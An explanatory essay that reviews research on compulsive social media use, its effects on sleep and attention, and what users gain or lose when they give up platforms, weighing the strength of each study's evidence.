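The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi would reserve the word "addiction" for the small number of people who cannot stop despite serious damage to their lives. In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), she argues that this strengthens the case against the platforms, because applying the word to average users shifts attention from app design to diagnosing individuals. But her rule leaves no name for the common experience of functioning well enough and still being unable to keep to one's own plans.

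The word "compulsive" can describe use that continues against the user's own intention but falls short of addiction. Mbioh's examples of such use include repeatedly checking notifications to relieve anxiety. The word describes a pattern of use rather than a kind of person, so it can apply on some days but not others. Clinicians also use it, as in obsessive-compulsive disorder, but here it does not imply that the user is ill or that the platform is to blame.

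Researchers can also measure compulsive use without settling what addiction is. They could ask people each evening how long they intend to spend on an app, log their actual use, and ask the next morning whether they regret any extra time. The question about regret is needed because people sometimes stay on longer for good reasons, such as a friend calling with news. The economists' estimate of how much use comes from self-control problems is a measure of this kind, though it measures time spent rather than how many people have a disorder.

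Hours of use alone can't show whether someone is addicted. A student who plans to watch four hours of YouTube on a free Sunday, and stops after four hours, has used it heavily but not compulsively. Her brother may average only 40 minutes a day, but his use is compulsive if he opens the app every night after resolving not to and stays until he is angry with himself.

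## Late-night use and sleep

Lost sleep is easier to study than addiction because wrist sensors can estimate sleep from movement. But most research covers screens or phones in general. Few studies isolate social media, and even fewer isolate a single platform.

### Four routes to lost sleep

*How and when screens are used* (Hjetland, Skogen and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways in which a phone in bed might reduce sleep. Time on the phone can replace sleep (displacement). Light from the screen can suppress melatonin, a hormone that helps set the body clock, and delay sleepiness. What users watch or read can leave them too alert to fall asleep (arousal). Notifications can wake them during the night.

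Displacement is the simplest of these, but a minute on the phone does not always cost a minute of sleep:

sleep lost = delay in falling asleep − delay in waking up

Suppose a student scrolls in bed until 11:30 instead of 11:00 and falls asleep at 11:45. How much sleep she lost to the extra 30 minutes of scrolling depends on what she would have done instead.

| Her situation | Asleep without the extra scrolling | Asleep with it | Delay in waking | Sleep lost |
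|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was ready to sleep at 11:00 and has an alarm | 11:15 | 11:45 | None | 30 minutes |
| She would have lain awake anyway and has an alarm | 11:35 | 11:45 | None | 10 minutes |
| She was ready to sleep at 11:00 and can lie in | 11:15 | 11:45 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |

If a user scrolls for 30 minutes, displacement alone can account for at most 30 minutes of lost sleep. If she loses 45, something else must be contributing, such as arousal.

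### Filming children at bedtime

Few people know exactly when they stopped scrolling and started trying to sleep, so questionnaires are a poor way to separate these routes. For *Screen Use at Bedtime and Sleep Duration and Quality Among Youths*, Brosnan, Haszard and colleagues (2024) instead used cameras to record 79 children aged 11 to 14 in Dunedin, New Zealand, on four nights each. A camera on the child's chest recorded the two hours before bed, an infrared camera then filmed the child in bed, and a wrist sensor estimated sleep. The researchers compared each child's nights with one another.

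Screen time before getting into bed averaged 56 minutes and made no clear difference to total sleep. On nights with screens, the children fell asleep 31 minutes later but also woke 27 minutes later. Nights without screens were rare, so both figures are imprecise.

The children averaged only 16 minutes of screen time in bed, but more of it was associated with shorter sleep. For every extra 10 minutes, they started trying to sleep 9 minutes later, fell asleep 7 minutes later, woke 3 minutes later and slept about 3 minutes less in total. At that rate, 30 minutes on a screen in bed would mean about 9 minutes less sleep.

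Once the children started trying to sleep, they fell asleep as quickly as on other nights, or slightly faster. Light and arousal should have slowed them down, so Brosnan and colleagues conclude that screens mainly displace sleep. This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out a small effect of light or arousal. A child who puts the phone down later is more tired and should fall asleep faster, which could hide such an effect.

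The type of activity also mattered. Ten minutes of passive use in bed, such as watching a film, was associated with 4 minutes less sleep, and ten minutes of interactive use, such as gaming or messaging, was associated with 9 minutes less. For gaming specifically, the figure was 17 minutes, which is more than displacement can explain. But only ten children played games in bed, and they may have done so on nights that were unusual in other ways.

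The results for social media are too imprecise to be very useful. The children averaged four minutes a night on it in bed. On nights when they used it in bed, they fell asleep 38 minutes later and woke 23 minutes later, but the estimated change in total sleep ranged from a loss of 31 minutes to a gain of 23.

### Light, arousal and notifications

Screen light and arousal have both had minimal effects on sleep in experiments, according to a theoretical review by Bauducco and colleagues (2024), which Hjetland and colleagues cite. A screen can lower melatonin without much changing when someone falls asleep. Doctors still often warn about light, and *Digital media exposure and pediatric health*, a set of recommendations from the Italian Society of Pediatrics, lists blue light, displacement and stimulation among the ways screens harm sleep.

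The evidence on arousal is harder to interpret because an average effect combines very different experiences. A cooking video might relax someone, while an argument in a group chat might keep them awake for an hour. Hjetland and colleagues suggest that bullying or upsetting content could harm sleep and that friendly contact could help it. A study that doesn't separate these kinds of social media use would miss both effects if they cancelled out. *Digital Devices Use and Sleep in Adolescents* cites one review that found moderate evidence linking social media, especially overuse, to poor sleep quality, and another that found the results inconsistent.

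Notifications could plausibly wake people, but researchers have studied this route least. Storey (2024), in *Nighttime Screen Use Tied to Teen Nightmares*, reports on a national study of young American adolescents. Those who left their ringers on overnight slept less and had more disturbed sleep than those who turned their phones off. However, families that require phones to be off at night may also have other bedtime rules, which could explain the difference. Rod and colleagues (2018) tracked the phones of 815 young adults and found that 12% had phone activity during their reported sleeping hours. Such activity may follow an alert, but people also pick up their phones because they are already awake.

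### Social media and other activities in bed

A survey of Norwegian students is the largest comparison of social media with other screen use in bed. Hjetland and colleagues analysed answers from about 45,000 full-time students aged 18 to 28, collected in early 2022. They found that 87% of the students used screens after going to bed, for an average of 42 minutes a night.

Among these students, each additional hour of screen time in bed was associated with 24 minutes less sleep and 59% higher odds of insomnia symptoms. If 30% of one group had symptoms, about 40% of a group that spent an extra hour on screens in bed would have them. At that rate, 30 minutes in bed with a phone would mean about 12 minutes less sleep, which is close to the estimate for the New Zealand children despite the very different methods.

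An extra hour went with about the same loss of sleep whether or not students used social media. The groups did differ in how well they slept overall:

| What students used in bed | Average screen time in bed | Average sleep | Insomnia symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only social media | 28 minutes | 7 h 46 min | 28% |
| Social media and other activities | 46 minutes | 7 h 34 min | 35% |
| Only other activities | 39 minutes | 7 h 23 min | 37% |
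| No screens | None | 7 h 34 min | 31% |

Students who used only social media slept best, even after the researchers adjusted for screen time. This is evidence against the idea that social media is unusually bad for sleep, but it doesn't show that social media helps. Students who struggle to sleep may choose audiobooks or familiar television series to help them fall asleep, which would make those activities look worse for sleep than they are. Hjetland and colleagues also suggest that students who use only social media may have more active friendships, which could protect their sleep.

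They see the similar losses across activities as support for displacement, since arousal should vary with the activity. But the survey's categories were too broad to show whether an engagement-optimised feed is worse than other social media, because "checking social media" could mean replying to a friend or watching an hour of recommended videos. A feed could also reduce sleep more by keeping people on their phones for longer, even if each minute did no more harm than a minute of television. Comparing equal amounts of screen time leaves that effect out.

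### Phone logs and sleep sensors

The Norwegian students estimated both their screen time and their sleep from memory. Studies that measure these more directly, or that compare different nights for the same person, tend to find weaker links between the two.

The newest meta-analysis, by Bourke and colleagues, combined 25 studies of day-to-day changes in screen use and sleep, with 4,562 participants aged 3 to 25. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Modest effects of daily screen time found on youth sleep* (2026) reports that people fell asleep slightly later after more screen time. The correlation was 0.079, so screen time explained about 0.6% of the variation in when they fell asleep. Screen time was not significantly linked to how long they slept. People rated their sleep as worse after using screens in bed, but barely worse after using them earlier in the evening, which fits the New Zealand results.

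*Beyond self‐report* (Breare, McAlpine and colleagues, 2026) followed 62 Australian students for two weeks, using daily logs from their phones and movement sensors on their wrists. Total time on social media had no clear relationship with any of the four sleep measures, either across students or from day to day for the same student. But students who used TikTok for an hour a day more than others fell asleep 26 minutes later on average, though they did not sleep less overall.

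The TikTok result is weak evidence, though it fits what one would expect of an absorbing feed. Two-fifths of the students never used the app, and the researchers tested several platforms against several sleep measures, so one or two links could easily have appeared by chance. People who naturally stay up late also have more quiet evening hours to watch TikTok. The logs gave only daily totals, so the researchers could not separate late-night use from use earlier in the day.

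Decorte, Poels and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep and smartphone use*, measured phone use in bed separately, using iPhone and Apple Watch data collected from 68 Belgian adults, with an average age of 44, over 14 days. They inferred when people were in bed from long periods with few steps. On days when people used their phones more in bed, they slept slightly more. The researchers doubt that this shows a benefit, since longer sleep may mean that people were less well rested. A simpler explanation may be that on days when people spend longer in bed, they have more time there both to scroll and to sleep.

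Larger samples suggest that differences between people are small too. *Associations Between Both Smartphone Addiction and Objectively Measured Smartphone Use and Sleep* compares university students by their logged phone use. Those who used their phones for at least nine hours a day slept about 7 minutes less than those who used them for under three. Students who used them for three to six hours slept about 5 minutes longer than the lightest users. Smartphone addiction, measured by questionnaire, was associated with about 15 minutes less sleep. How people use their phones may therefore matter more than how long they use them, though anxiety, for example, could both raise a student's addiction score and keep her awake.

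*Electronic Screen Use and Sleep Duration and Timing in Adults* (JAMA Network Open, 2025) links daily screen use to about 50 minutes less sleep a week, or 7 minutes a night. The link was stronger among adults who are naturally most alert in the evening.

A few people could have lost a lot of sleep even though these averages are small. Many participants could also make up for a late night by getting up later. Teenagers with a fixed school start are less able to do that than university students, so results from university students may underestimate how much sleep these teenagers lose.

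### When poor sleep comes first

People who can't sleep often pick up their phones, which may explain part of the link that surveys find between late-night use and poor sleep. In the Norwegian survey, students who avoided screens in bed slept no longer than those who used them. Some may have given up screens because they slept badly.

A person's body clock can also make screens look more harmful than they are. Hisler and colleagues (2020) found that the link between gaming and short sleep in adolescents disappeared once they accounted for who was naturally a night owl. Night owls would have been awake anyway and were filling the time with games. The links for social media and internet use weakened but did not disappear, so the body clock seems to explain only part of them.

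According to Psychiatric Times (2026), researchers at a sleep conference reported that teenagers used their phones for longer late at night on evenings when they had used them more than usual before bed. Because this compares each teenager's own nights, the difference between night owls and early risers doesn't explain it. The early use may have led to the later use, or something that happened that day, such as a quarrel with a friend, may have caused both.

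*Bedtime Screen Use Behaviors and Sleep Outcomes in Early Adolescents* (2024) reports that children who used social media at bedtime slept less and had more disturbed sleep a year later. But a child who is a night owl at 11 will probably still be one at 12, so her body clock could explain both findings.

Phone use and poor sleep can also make each other worse. Someone who has lain awake for 20 minutes may reach for her phone and then watch for an hour. Surveys record only the total, so they cannot separate the time she would have spent awake anyway from the time the phone added. Randomised experiments can separate the two. The best such evidence comes from experiments that blocked mobile internet on people's phones, which the next section covers.

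### What teenagers and parents report

Teenagers report more harm than the sensor studies suggest. The Star's *More than four in 10 teens say social media harms their sleep* (2025) describes a Pew survey, published that April, in which 45% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said social media hurts the amount of sleep they get. Later that year, Faverio and colleagues asked TikTok users about that app alone and found a lower figure, 37%. Parents were more worried. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,125 parents whose teenagers use social media, and 40% said it had hurt their teenager's sleep a little, 15% said a lot, and only 5% said it had helped.

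These answers are compatible with small average effects. If 45% of teenagers lost 15 minutes a night and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be about 7 minutes, which a small study could easily miss. Teenagers may also be thinking of a few very late nights, or of going to bed later than they meant to, even if they made up the sleep at the weekend. But they have heard many warnings that phones ruin sleep, and may blame their phones for tiredness that has other causes. Parents also can't see much of what their teenagers do in their bedrooms at night.

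### The bedtime reminders that increased late-night use

Few experiments have tested the effect of a platform encouraging its users to go to sleep. Luo and colleagues studied one on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users, who typically spend about 1.8 hours a day on it. The company had 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, record friendly videos of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. The campaign was partly for public relations, but the company also recognised that people who lose too much sleep may eventually stop using the app.

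The company placed the reminders in the ordinary feed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it randomly chose 10% of users and changed how the software ranked videos for them between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = usual score + b

The bonus b applied only to reminder videos, and only until the user had received one. It made a reminder more likely to appear, but the reminder still had to outrank other videos.

Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 users, half from the group with the bonus and half from the rest. In the bonus group, use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher during the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. Live-stream viewing, which the change to the feed did not affect, stayed the same. Use also stayed the same among people who never opened the app during those hours.

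Only 18.48% of users in the group with the bonus received a reminder, compared with 2.26% of the others, so about 16% of the group received one because of the bonus. If the whole 14.75% increase came from these users, their late-night use must have risen by roughly 91% (14.75 ÷ 0.162). Luo and colleagues estimate 93%. It is surprising that one clip of under 30 seconds could nearly double someone's late-night use for a week.

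Late-night use remained about 3.6% to 6.9% higher in the eight weeks after the bonus campaign ended. Total use stayed up by about 1% for six weeks before the difference faded.

### Did the software learn a taste for celebrities?

Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the recommender system new data about its users' tastes. If the system underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos, it rarely shows her any, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign put a reminder featuring a celebrity in her feed. If she watched to the end, or watched more celebrity videos afterwards, the system could correct its estimate and keep showing her similar videos after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration", because the bonus made the system show videos that it would normally have ranked too low.

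Changes in the feed offer some support. Celebrity entertainment made up a larger share of recommendations for the group with the bonus, both during the campaign and in the following weeks. Among 38 categories, the ones that fans of celebrity videos also tended to see generally gained more. Mere curiosity about the reminders would not easily explain such a lasting change.

But the changes were very small. Celebrity entertainment rose from its usual 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.06% during the campaign, a relative increase of 1.46%. Games gained more. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest shift towards celebrity content among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, because the software had the most to learn about them. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

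People became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the software had become better at choosing videos within each category. If the reminders had worked as adverts for celebrity content, the increase should have been concentrated in celebrity and related videos. The researchers accept, however, that advertising may explain part of the result.

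The experiment did not separate the effect of the advice to sleep from the effect of the celebrities who gave it. A fuller test would also have shown some users the same celebrities talking about something else, and others an unknown doctor telling them to go to bed. Without those groups, nobody can tell whether the advice itself had no effect, slightly reduced use, or annoyed people into staying up. The result also may not apply to reminders that interrupt the feed, such as those on YouTube and TikTok, because they don't add a new kind of video for the recommendation software to learn from.

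It is also unclear whether the extra use harmed anyone. Users may have enjoyed the additional viewing if the software was matching videos to their tastes more accurately, and Luo and colleagues leave open how it affected users' welfare. They also did not measure sleep. Extra viewing at 3 a.m. probably displaced sleep for many users, but some would have been night-shift workers or people who were already awake. For confidentiality, Luo and colleagues report the increase in late-night use only in relative terms, so readers can't calculate how many minutes of sleep users could have lost.

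## Distraction and the capacity to pay attention

A student who loses an hour's sleep to TikTok may concentrate worse the next day, but critics say these platforms also harm concentration more directly. They may interrupt her while she works, so that she loses her place in an essay each time she checks Instagram. They may take time from her work, so that she writes for one hour instead of two. Heavy use may also gradually weaken her ability to concentrate, so that she struggles even in a library with her phone at home.

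Platforms may take time from other tasks, interrupt those tasks, or weaken people's ability to concentrate, and evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. An hour of YouTube can leave a student with less time for an essay, as an hour of football would, without making her less able to concentrate on it. A school that collects phones every morning would prevent interruptions in class but wouldn't restore any ability to concentrate that students had already lost through years of scrolling.

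### Interruptions

There is good evidence that interruptions disrupt work. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* describes research in which interruptions of 2.8 seconds broke people's concentration and led to more errors in a step-by-step task. This fits the finding that people feel more attentive when their notifications arrive in batches. But turning notifications off would leave most interruptions in place, because people start most phone checks without any alert.

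A break spent watching short videos may also make people forget what they were about to do. Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) tested prospective memory, which is remembering to do something you intended to do, such as taking a cake out of the oven. According to *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026), rapid switching between clips significantly impairs people's ability to remember their intentions and act on them. *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* suggests that this happens because people have to keep watching for the right moment to act, and frequent changes of content disrupt this.

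*Seeing Your Mindless Face* extends the finding to the intention to stop watching. Some users may forget that they meant to stop, but many people who scroll in bed remember that they meant to be asleep by now, and better memory would not help them. The effect of a single break also does not show whether months of watching weaken memory.

### The phone on the desk

Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017) claimed in *Brain Drain* that a phone can impair thinking even when it doesn't interrupt anyone. They argued that people have a limited supply of attention and use some of it to keep themselves from attending to the phone, even when they stay focused on the task. In their experiments, having a phone nearby reduced people's working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds) and their performance on reasoning problems. If they were right, silencing a phone would not be enough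 to prevent this effect, and people would need to leave it in another room.

The claim has not held up well in replications. Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022), in *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect*, repeated the second original experiment with an analysis plan registered in advance. They had people leave their phones on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or outside the room, switched on or off. FORRT's *Brain Drain*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that the phone's location made no difference to working memory or to a test of holding back responses. However, Skowronek, Seifert and Lindberg (2023), in *The mere presence of a smartphone reduces basal attentional performance*, found that people aged 20 to 34 did worse on a concentration test with a phone present.

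Reviews that combine many experiments also disagree. Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist*, found a negative effect across 22 studies, but they combined studies of using a phone with studies of merely having one nearby. Using a phone is distracting, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of a phone lying untouched on a desk. Parry (2024), in *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance*, analysed only the presence of a phone, with 7,093 participants in total. He ran six separate analyses for different mental abilities and found one statistically significant effect, on working memory. He told Scientific American that this effect was smaller than earlier research had suggested.

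If phones had no effect, at least one of six independent tests would still be significant about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26). But working memory is one of the abilities that the original theory predicted would suffer, so Parry's result is a little more convincing than this calculation alone implies. The effect is probably small or absent. Any effect also concerns phones in general, and a phone without social media might be just as distracting.

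### Time taken from study and work

Time spent on a platform takes time from other activities, but not necessarily from work. The experiments that tracked how people spent their time after cutting down on Facebook or Instagram did not establish how much of it went to studying.

Evidence about learning comes mainly from Jason Nagata, the paediatrician who studies screen time, and his colleagues. In a research letter published in 2025, they followed 6,554 American children from the age of 9 or 10 for two years. About 58% used little or no social media throughout. Another 37% started low and rose to an average of 1.3 hours a day, and 6% rose to more than three hours. HealthDay's *Increasing social media use in early teen years tied to cognitive performance* (2025) gives the differences in test scores, in points, between each of these groups and the children who used little or none:

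| Test | Low but rising use | High and rising use |
|---|---|---|
| Reading words aloud | −1.39 | −1.68 |
| Picture vocabulary | −2.09 | −3.85 |
| Remembering a sequence of pictures | −2.03 | −4.51 |
| Overall score | −0.85 | −1.76 |

Petrova (2025) notes in *Higher social media engagement linked to reduced performance on cognitive assessments* that all the groups had average scores within the normal range. The groups also did not differ significantly on the Flanker test, in which a child responds to one symbol while ignoring distracting ones beside it. This is some evidence against a general weakening of attention, although it comes from only one short test.

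Nagata suggests that social media displaces reading and schoolwork. An editorial published with the letter supported this explanation, arguing that the differences were largest in skills that children learn, such as vocabulary. But the largest difference in the table is in remembering a sequence of pictures, which depends much less on what a child has read or studied. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to record how long the children spent reading and doing homework, and check whether that time fell as social media use rose.

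In *Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory*, Nagata, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied 7,528 children from the same national project. The children heard a list of 15 words five times and recalled as many as they could each time. The average total was about 44 out of a possible 75. Children whose use was high and rising recalled 1.9 fewer words in total than those who used little or none, and children whose use was low but rising recalled 1.4 fewer. These differences, about 0.2 and 0.15 SD, remained after the researchers adjusted for family income, ADHD symptoms, other screen time and the children's scores two years earlier.

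The small gap between the two groups of users is puzzling if social media is the cause. By age 13, the lighter users averaged 0.8 hours a day and the heavier users 3.1, while the comparison group averaged 0.1. If every hour did as much harm as the first, the heavier users would have been about six words behind (1.4 ÷ 0.7 × 3), but they were less than two behind. Perhaps the first hour replaces the most valuable activities, or children who are not on social media by 13 have families that are unusual in ways the adjustments did not capture.

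*Associations of Sleep, Screen Time, and Extracurricular Activities With Cognitive Development* shows how hard such results are to interpret. Children who spent less time on social media made larger gains in mental performance, but so did children who spent less time on physical activity. Physical activity probably doesn't harm mental performance, so the association with social media may not be causal either.

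Researchers also disagree about whether such small differences matter. The psychologist Chris Ferguson, whom Petrova quotes, thinks the effects in the 2025 letter are so small that they are probably statistical noise. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association argues in a Michigan Public report (2025) that a slight difference at this age can put children on different paths and become a large gap within a few years. Testing his prediction would require following children for longer. The later memory results are probably not due to chance, because they are large relative to their margins of error, but unmeasured differences between families could easily explain them. The data for both studies end in 2020, the year Instagram launched Reels, so they mostly describe children's use of an older kind of social media.

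### Short videos and poor attention

The case that short videos weaken attention itself relies heavily on *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), a *Psychological Bulletin* review of 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who used short videos more had poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (−0.41). They also had poorer overall mental performance (−0.34) and poorer mental health (−0.21). Short-video use was weakly linked to memory and language, and not linked to reasoning.

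A correlation of −0.38 is substantial. Someone whose use is one standard deviation above average, higher than that of about 84% of people, would on average be at around the 35th percentile for attention. But the figure for mental performance comes from only 14 of the studies. Across the whole review, 87% of studies were correlational, and the rest compared groups. Only about half adjusted for any other differences between people, most often age and gender, and about 10% adjusted for use of other social media.

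The results also depend on how researchers measured use. Silicon Canals reports that, in the review, mental performance was only weakly linked to time spent watching but much more strongly linked to answers on addiction questionnaires. Someone who struggles to resist impulses will probably also struggle to stop watching videos, and will say so on the questionnaire. Poor inhibitory control would then correlate with "addiction" to short videos even if the videos had no effect on anyone's mind.

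*Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality* has a similar result for medical students. Attention control was worse among students who watched short videos more often, but was unrelated to how long they watched. Frequent checking might train people to be distractible, or people who are already distractible might check more often.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a theory of how the videos could do lasting harm. People who get used to fast, exciting clips may find slower tasks such as reading less stimulating, and may learn to swipe away from anything that is not immediately interesting. This is plausible, but the videos could affect people's willingness to concentrate more than their ability to do so. A student who now finds novels dull may still concentrate well when an exam requires it.

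The review mentions one longer-term experiment, by Lin and colleagues (2024). They found the usual correlation between heavy viewing and poor sustained attention in a survey, but in the experiment, attention did not change significantly after people used short videos. This is a reason not to treat the correlation as a measure of the harm, though a single null result can't rule out a small effect or one that takes years to develop.

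Research on young people is no stronger. Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the endless scroll*, reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or under and found that 88% measured participants only once. None used phone logs or data from the apps. The threshold for "excessive" use ranged from two hours a day to seven. Ebster and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for 12 studies and very low for the other 30.

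Their review includes a study of brain activity in 29 Austrian students. Those who said they watched TikTok for more than four hours a day had a weaker electrical response when a rare target appeared on a screen, which usually suggests less attention to it. The study compared 14 heavy users with 15 lighter ones, and the difference could have existed before any of them installed TikTok, so it does not show that the app damaged their brains.

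### Do inattentive children choose social media?

Karolinska Institutet's *Using social media may impair children’s attention* (2025) describes a Swedish-led study that followed 8,324 American children for four years from age 9 or 10. The children reported their screen use and their parents rated their attention. Average social media use rose from about 30 minutes a day at age 9 to 2.5 hours at 13. Children who used social media heavily gradually became more inattentive, but not more hyperactive or impulsive. The effect was small for each child.

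Children who were already inattentive did not go on to use social media more, so the researchers think the social media use came before the inattention. The Dutch study of problematic use and ADHD symptoms also found that the use came before the symptoms. An earlier American study, summarised in *Digital Media Use Associated with ADHD Symptom Development Among Adolescents* (2019), found that high-school students who used digital media many times a day were about 10% more likely to report ADHD symptoms over the next two years.

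Other research points the opposite way. *Childhood internalizing, externalizing and attention symptoms predict changes* (2024) followed 9,066 American children for a year and found that attention symptoms predicted later changes in their screen time. Genes may also affect both screen time and attention. In a study of more than 4,200 children described in Scimex's *Genetics may influence childhood attention issues more than screen time*, genes were involved in most of the link between screen time and attention problems. The link remained when the Swedish-led team accounted for genetic risk for ADHD, but current genetic measures capture only part of what children inherit.

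Even if social media caused the inattention that parents noticed, recommended videos may not be to blame. The Swedish-led study found no link between inattention and watching television or videos, and its definition of social media included the messaging app Messenger. Torkel Klingberg, one of the researchers, attributes the result to interruptions from messages and notifications, and to the distracting thought that one may have arrived. A parent who sees her son glance at his phone throughout his homework will probably rate him as inattentive, but he might concentrate well without the phone.

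### Two weeks without mobile internet

The most informative experiment on attention is *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were 467 American and Canadian iPhone users, with an average age of 32, who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online with a laptop or tablet. A randomly chosen group started at once, while the rest served as a comparison group for two weeks before starting their own block.

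Only 266 people set up the block, and 119 (about a quarter of those who had agreed to it) kept it active for at least 10 of the 14 days. Even so, among people who sent in records of their phone use, average screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day in the first group and from 336 to 322 in the waiting group.

The researchers measured sustained attention with a five-minute test in which pictures of cities and mountains fade into one another. People press a key for each city (90% of the pictures) and hold back when a mountain appears. The first group's accuracy score rose from 2.75 to 2.91 while its internet was blocked, and the waiting group's hardly changed (2.85 to 2.81). The waiting group's score then rose to 3.00 during its own block. Practice at the test is unlikely to explain these gains, because each group improved only while its internet was blocked.

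Castelo and colleagues compare the gain to reversing ten years of ageing, or to about a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and adults with ADHD, but the effect is small by the usual standards. During the first two weeks, 59% of people with the block improved on the test, compared with 46% without it.

The paper also reports that 91% of participants improved in at least one of attention, mental health and well-being, but this clearly overstates the share of people whom the block helped. Scores go up and down anyway, and with three measures most people will improve on at least one. In the waiting group, 47% improved in well-being, 52% in mental health and 46% in attention before their block began. If these changes were independent, about 86% of that group would have improved on at least one measure (1 − 0.53 × 0.48 × 0.54). The true share was probably lower, because well-being and mental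 health tend to move together.

Well-being and mental health improved more than attention, with average gains of 0.46 and 0.57, compared with 0.24 for attention. (These figures are the average change divided by how much the change varied between people, so they aren't directly comparable with the SDs used for other studies.) People also reported spending more time with others in person, exercising and being in nature. But the results for well-being, mental health and time use are all self-reports from people who knew what the study was about, and 83% of them had wanted to use their phones less.

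Expectations seem to have affected some answers. After two weeks, people in the waiting group reported fewer lapses of attention, although they had not yet blocked their internet and their test scores had not improved. The reduction was much smaller than in the group with the block, but it is a reason to find the objective test more convincing than people's own reports.

The evidence on sleep is weaker. Participants reported sleeping 7.39 hours a night during the block, up from 7.10 before it, a gain of about 17 minutes. This compares the same people before and during the block, and relies on their memory of the past week. Their answers before the block had a standard deviation of 2.75 hours, so wide that some people must have had very unusual sleep or answered carelessly. The gain is plausible, given the findings on phones in bed, but we can't be very confident of it from this experiment.

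Only 244 of the 467 participants provided usable attention scores at all three time points, and those who completed the study had better attention at the start than those who dropped out. The dropout rate was similar in both groups, so it should not have created the effect, but the result may not apply to people who find concentrating hardest.

The bigger limitation for the case against TikTok or Instagram is that the block removed far more than feeds. Participants also lost email, news, games, shopping and online maps on their phones, but could still watch TikTok on a laptop. Losing any of these may have improved their attention. More time offline, better self-control and longer sleep statistically accounted for much of the gain in well-being, but none accounted for the gain in attention. Castelo and colleagues suggest that participants may have had more practice at doing one thing at a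 time.

The experiment also doesn't show lasting damage. If attention improves within two weeks, whatever had been holding it back was at least partly reversible. When the first group got mobile internet back, its score fell only slightly, to 2.85, but its members were still using their phones less than before the study. A more targeted experiment would block only recommended feeds for one group and everything except those feeds for another. It would test attention again some weeks after both groups had returned to their old habits.

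### Are attention spans getting shorter?

The best way to check whether attention spans have shrunk since smartphones arrived is to compare results on the same test over many years. Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig (2024) pooled results from 1990 to 2021 on the d2, a short timed test of concentration, and found no general decline. This is evidence against the common belief that attention spans have collapsed, although a short test can't show whether people have become worse at concentrating for an hour, and the results end only a year after Instagram launched Reels. Data on how quickly people swipe are a poor guide to attention span, because someone who leaves a video after three seconds may just know that a better one is a swipe away.

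ADHD diagnoses are not a good guide to children's attention either. They have risen in Sweden and elsewhere over roughly the same 15 years as screen use, and Klingberg thinks social media might explain part of the increase. But the number also depends on how many parents seek help and how doctors apply the criteria, so it can rise even if children's attention stays the same.

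## What people gain and lose when they stop

Someone who loses sleep or study time to Instagram may still be glad to have it, because she also gets jokes, news and friends from it. One way to weigh the harms and benefits together is to take the platform away and see whether she is better or worse off. The results seem contradictory at first, because people ask for a lot of money to give up a platform for a month, but those who give one up feel slightly better on average.

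### The price of leaving

The ordinary version of Facebook is free, so economists can't infer its value from a price. They ask users how much they would have to be paid to leave for a month, and then pay some of them to do it. Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used this approach for digital services in 2019, and others have since applied it to particular platforms.

A common version gives people a reason to answer honestly. Each user names the lowest payment she would accept to leave, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she is paid that amount and leaves. If it is lower, she keeps her account and gets nothing. Suppose the lowest payment she would accept is $50. She does best by naming $50, because any other figure could leave her worse off. If she names $80 and the computer offers $70, she misses a deal she would have liked. If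 she names $20 and the computer offers $30, she has to leave for less than the account is worth to her.

*Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) used this and similar methods with 19,923 American users. On average, people wanted $101 to leave Facebook for a month, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. At those rates, each platform is worth roughly $900 to $1,200 a year to its average user. Only 8% to 24% of the value came from users' connections to particular people.

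Users who spent more time on a platform also asked for more money to leave it. This fits the view that people spend time on what they value, but the price alone can't show whether someone enjoys a platform or finds it hard to stop. A heavy smoker would also ask for more than a light one to give up cigarettes. The price also depends heavily on the assumption that everybody else stays.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

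In 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues had 580 people deactivate Facebook for four weeks and compared them with 1,081 who did not. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a paper on self-control tools, summarises the results. People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television and seeing friends and family, and their well-being improved. They used Facebook much less after the experiment ended. They may have discovered that they didn't miss it much, or their habit may have weakened, as people's habits did when Allcott later paid them to use their phones less.

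*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment, run with Meta in 2020. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the US presidential election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week. Meta's researchers worked on the study, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

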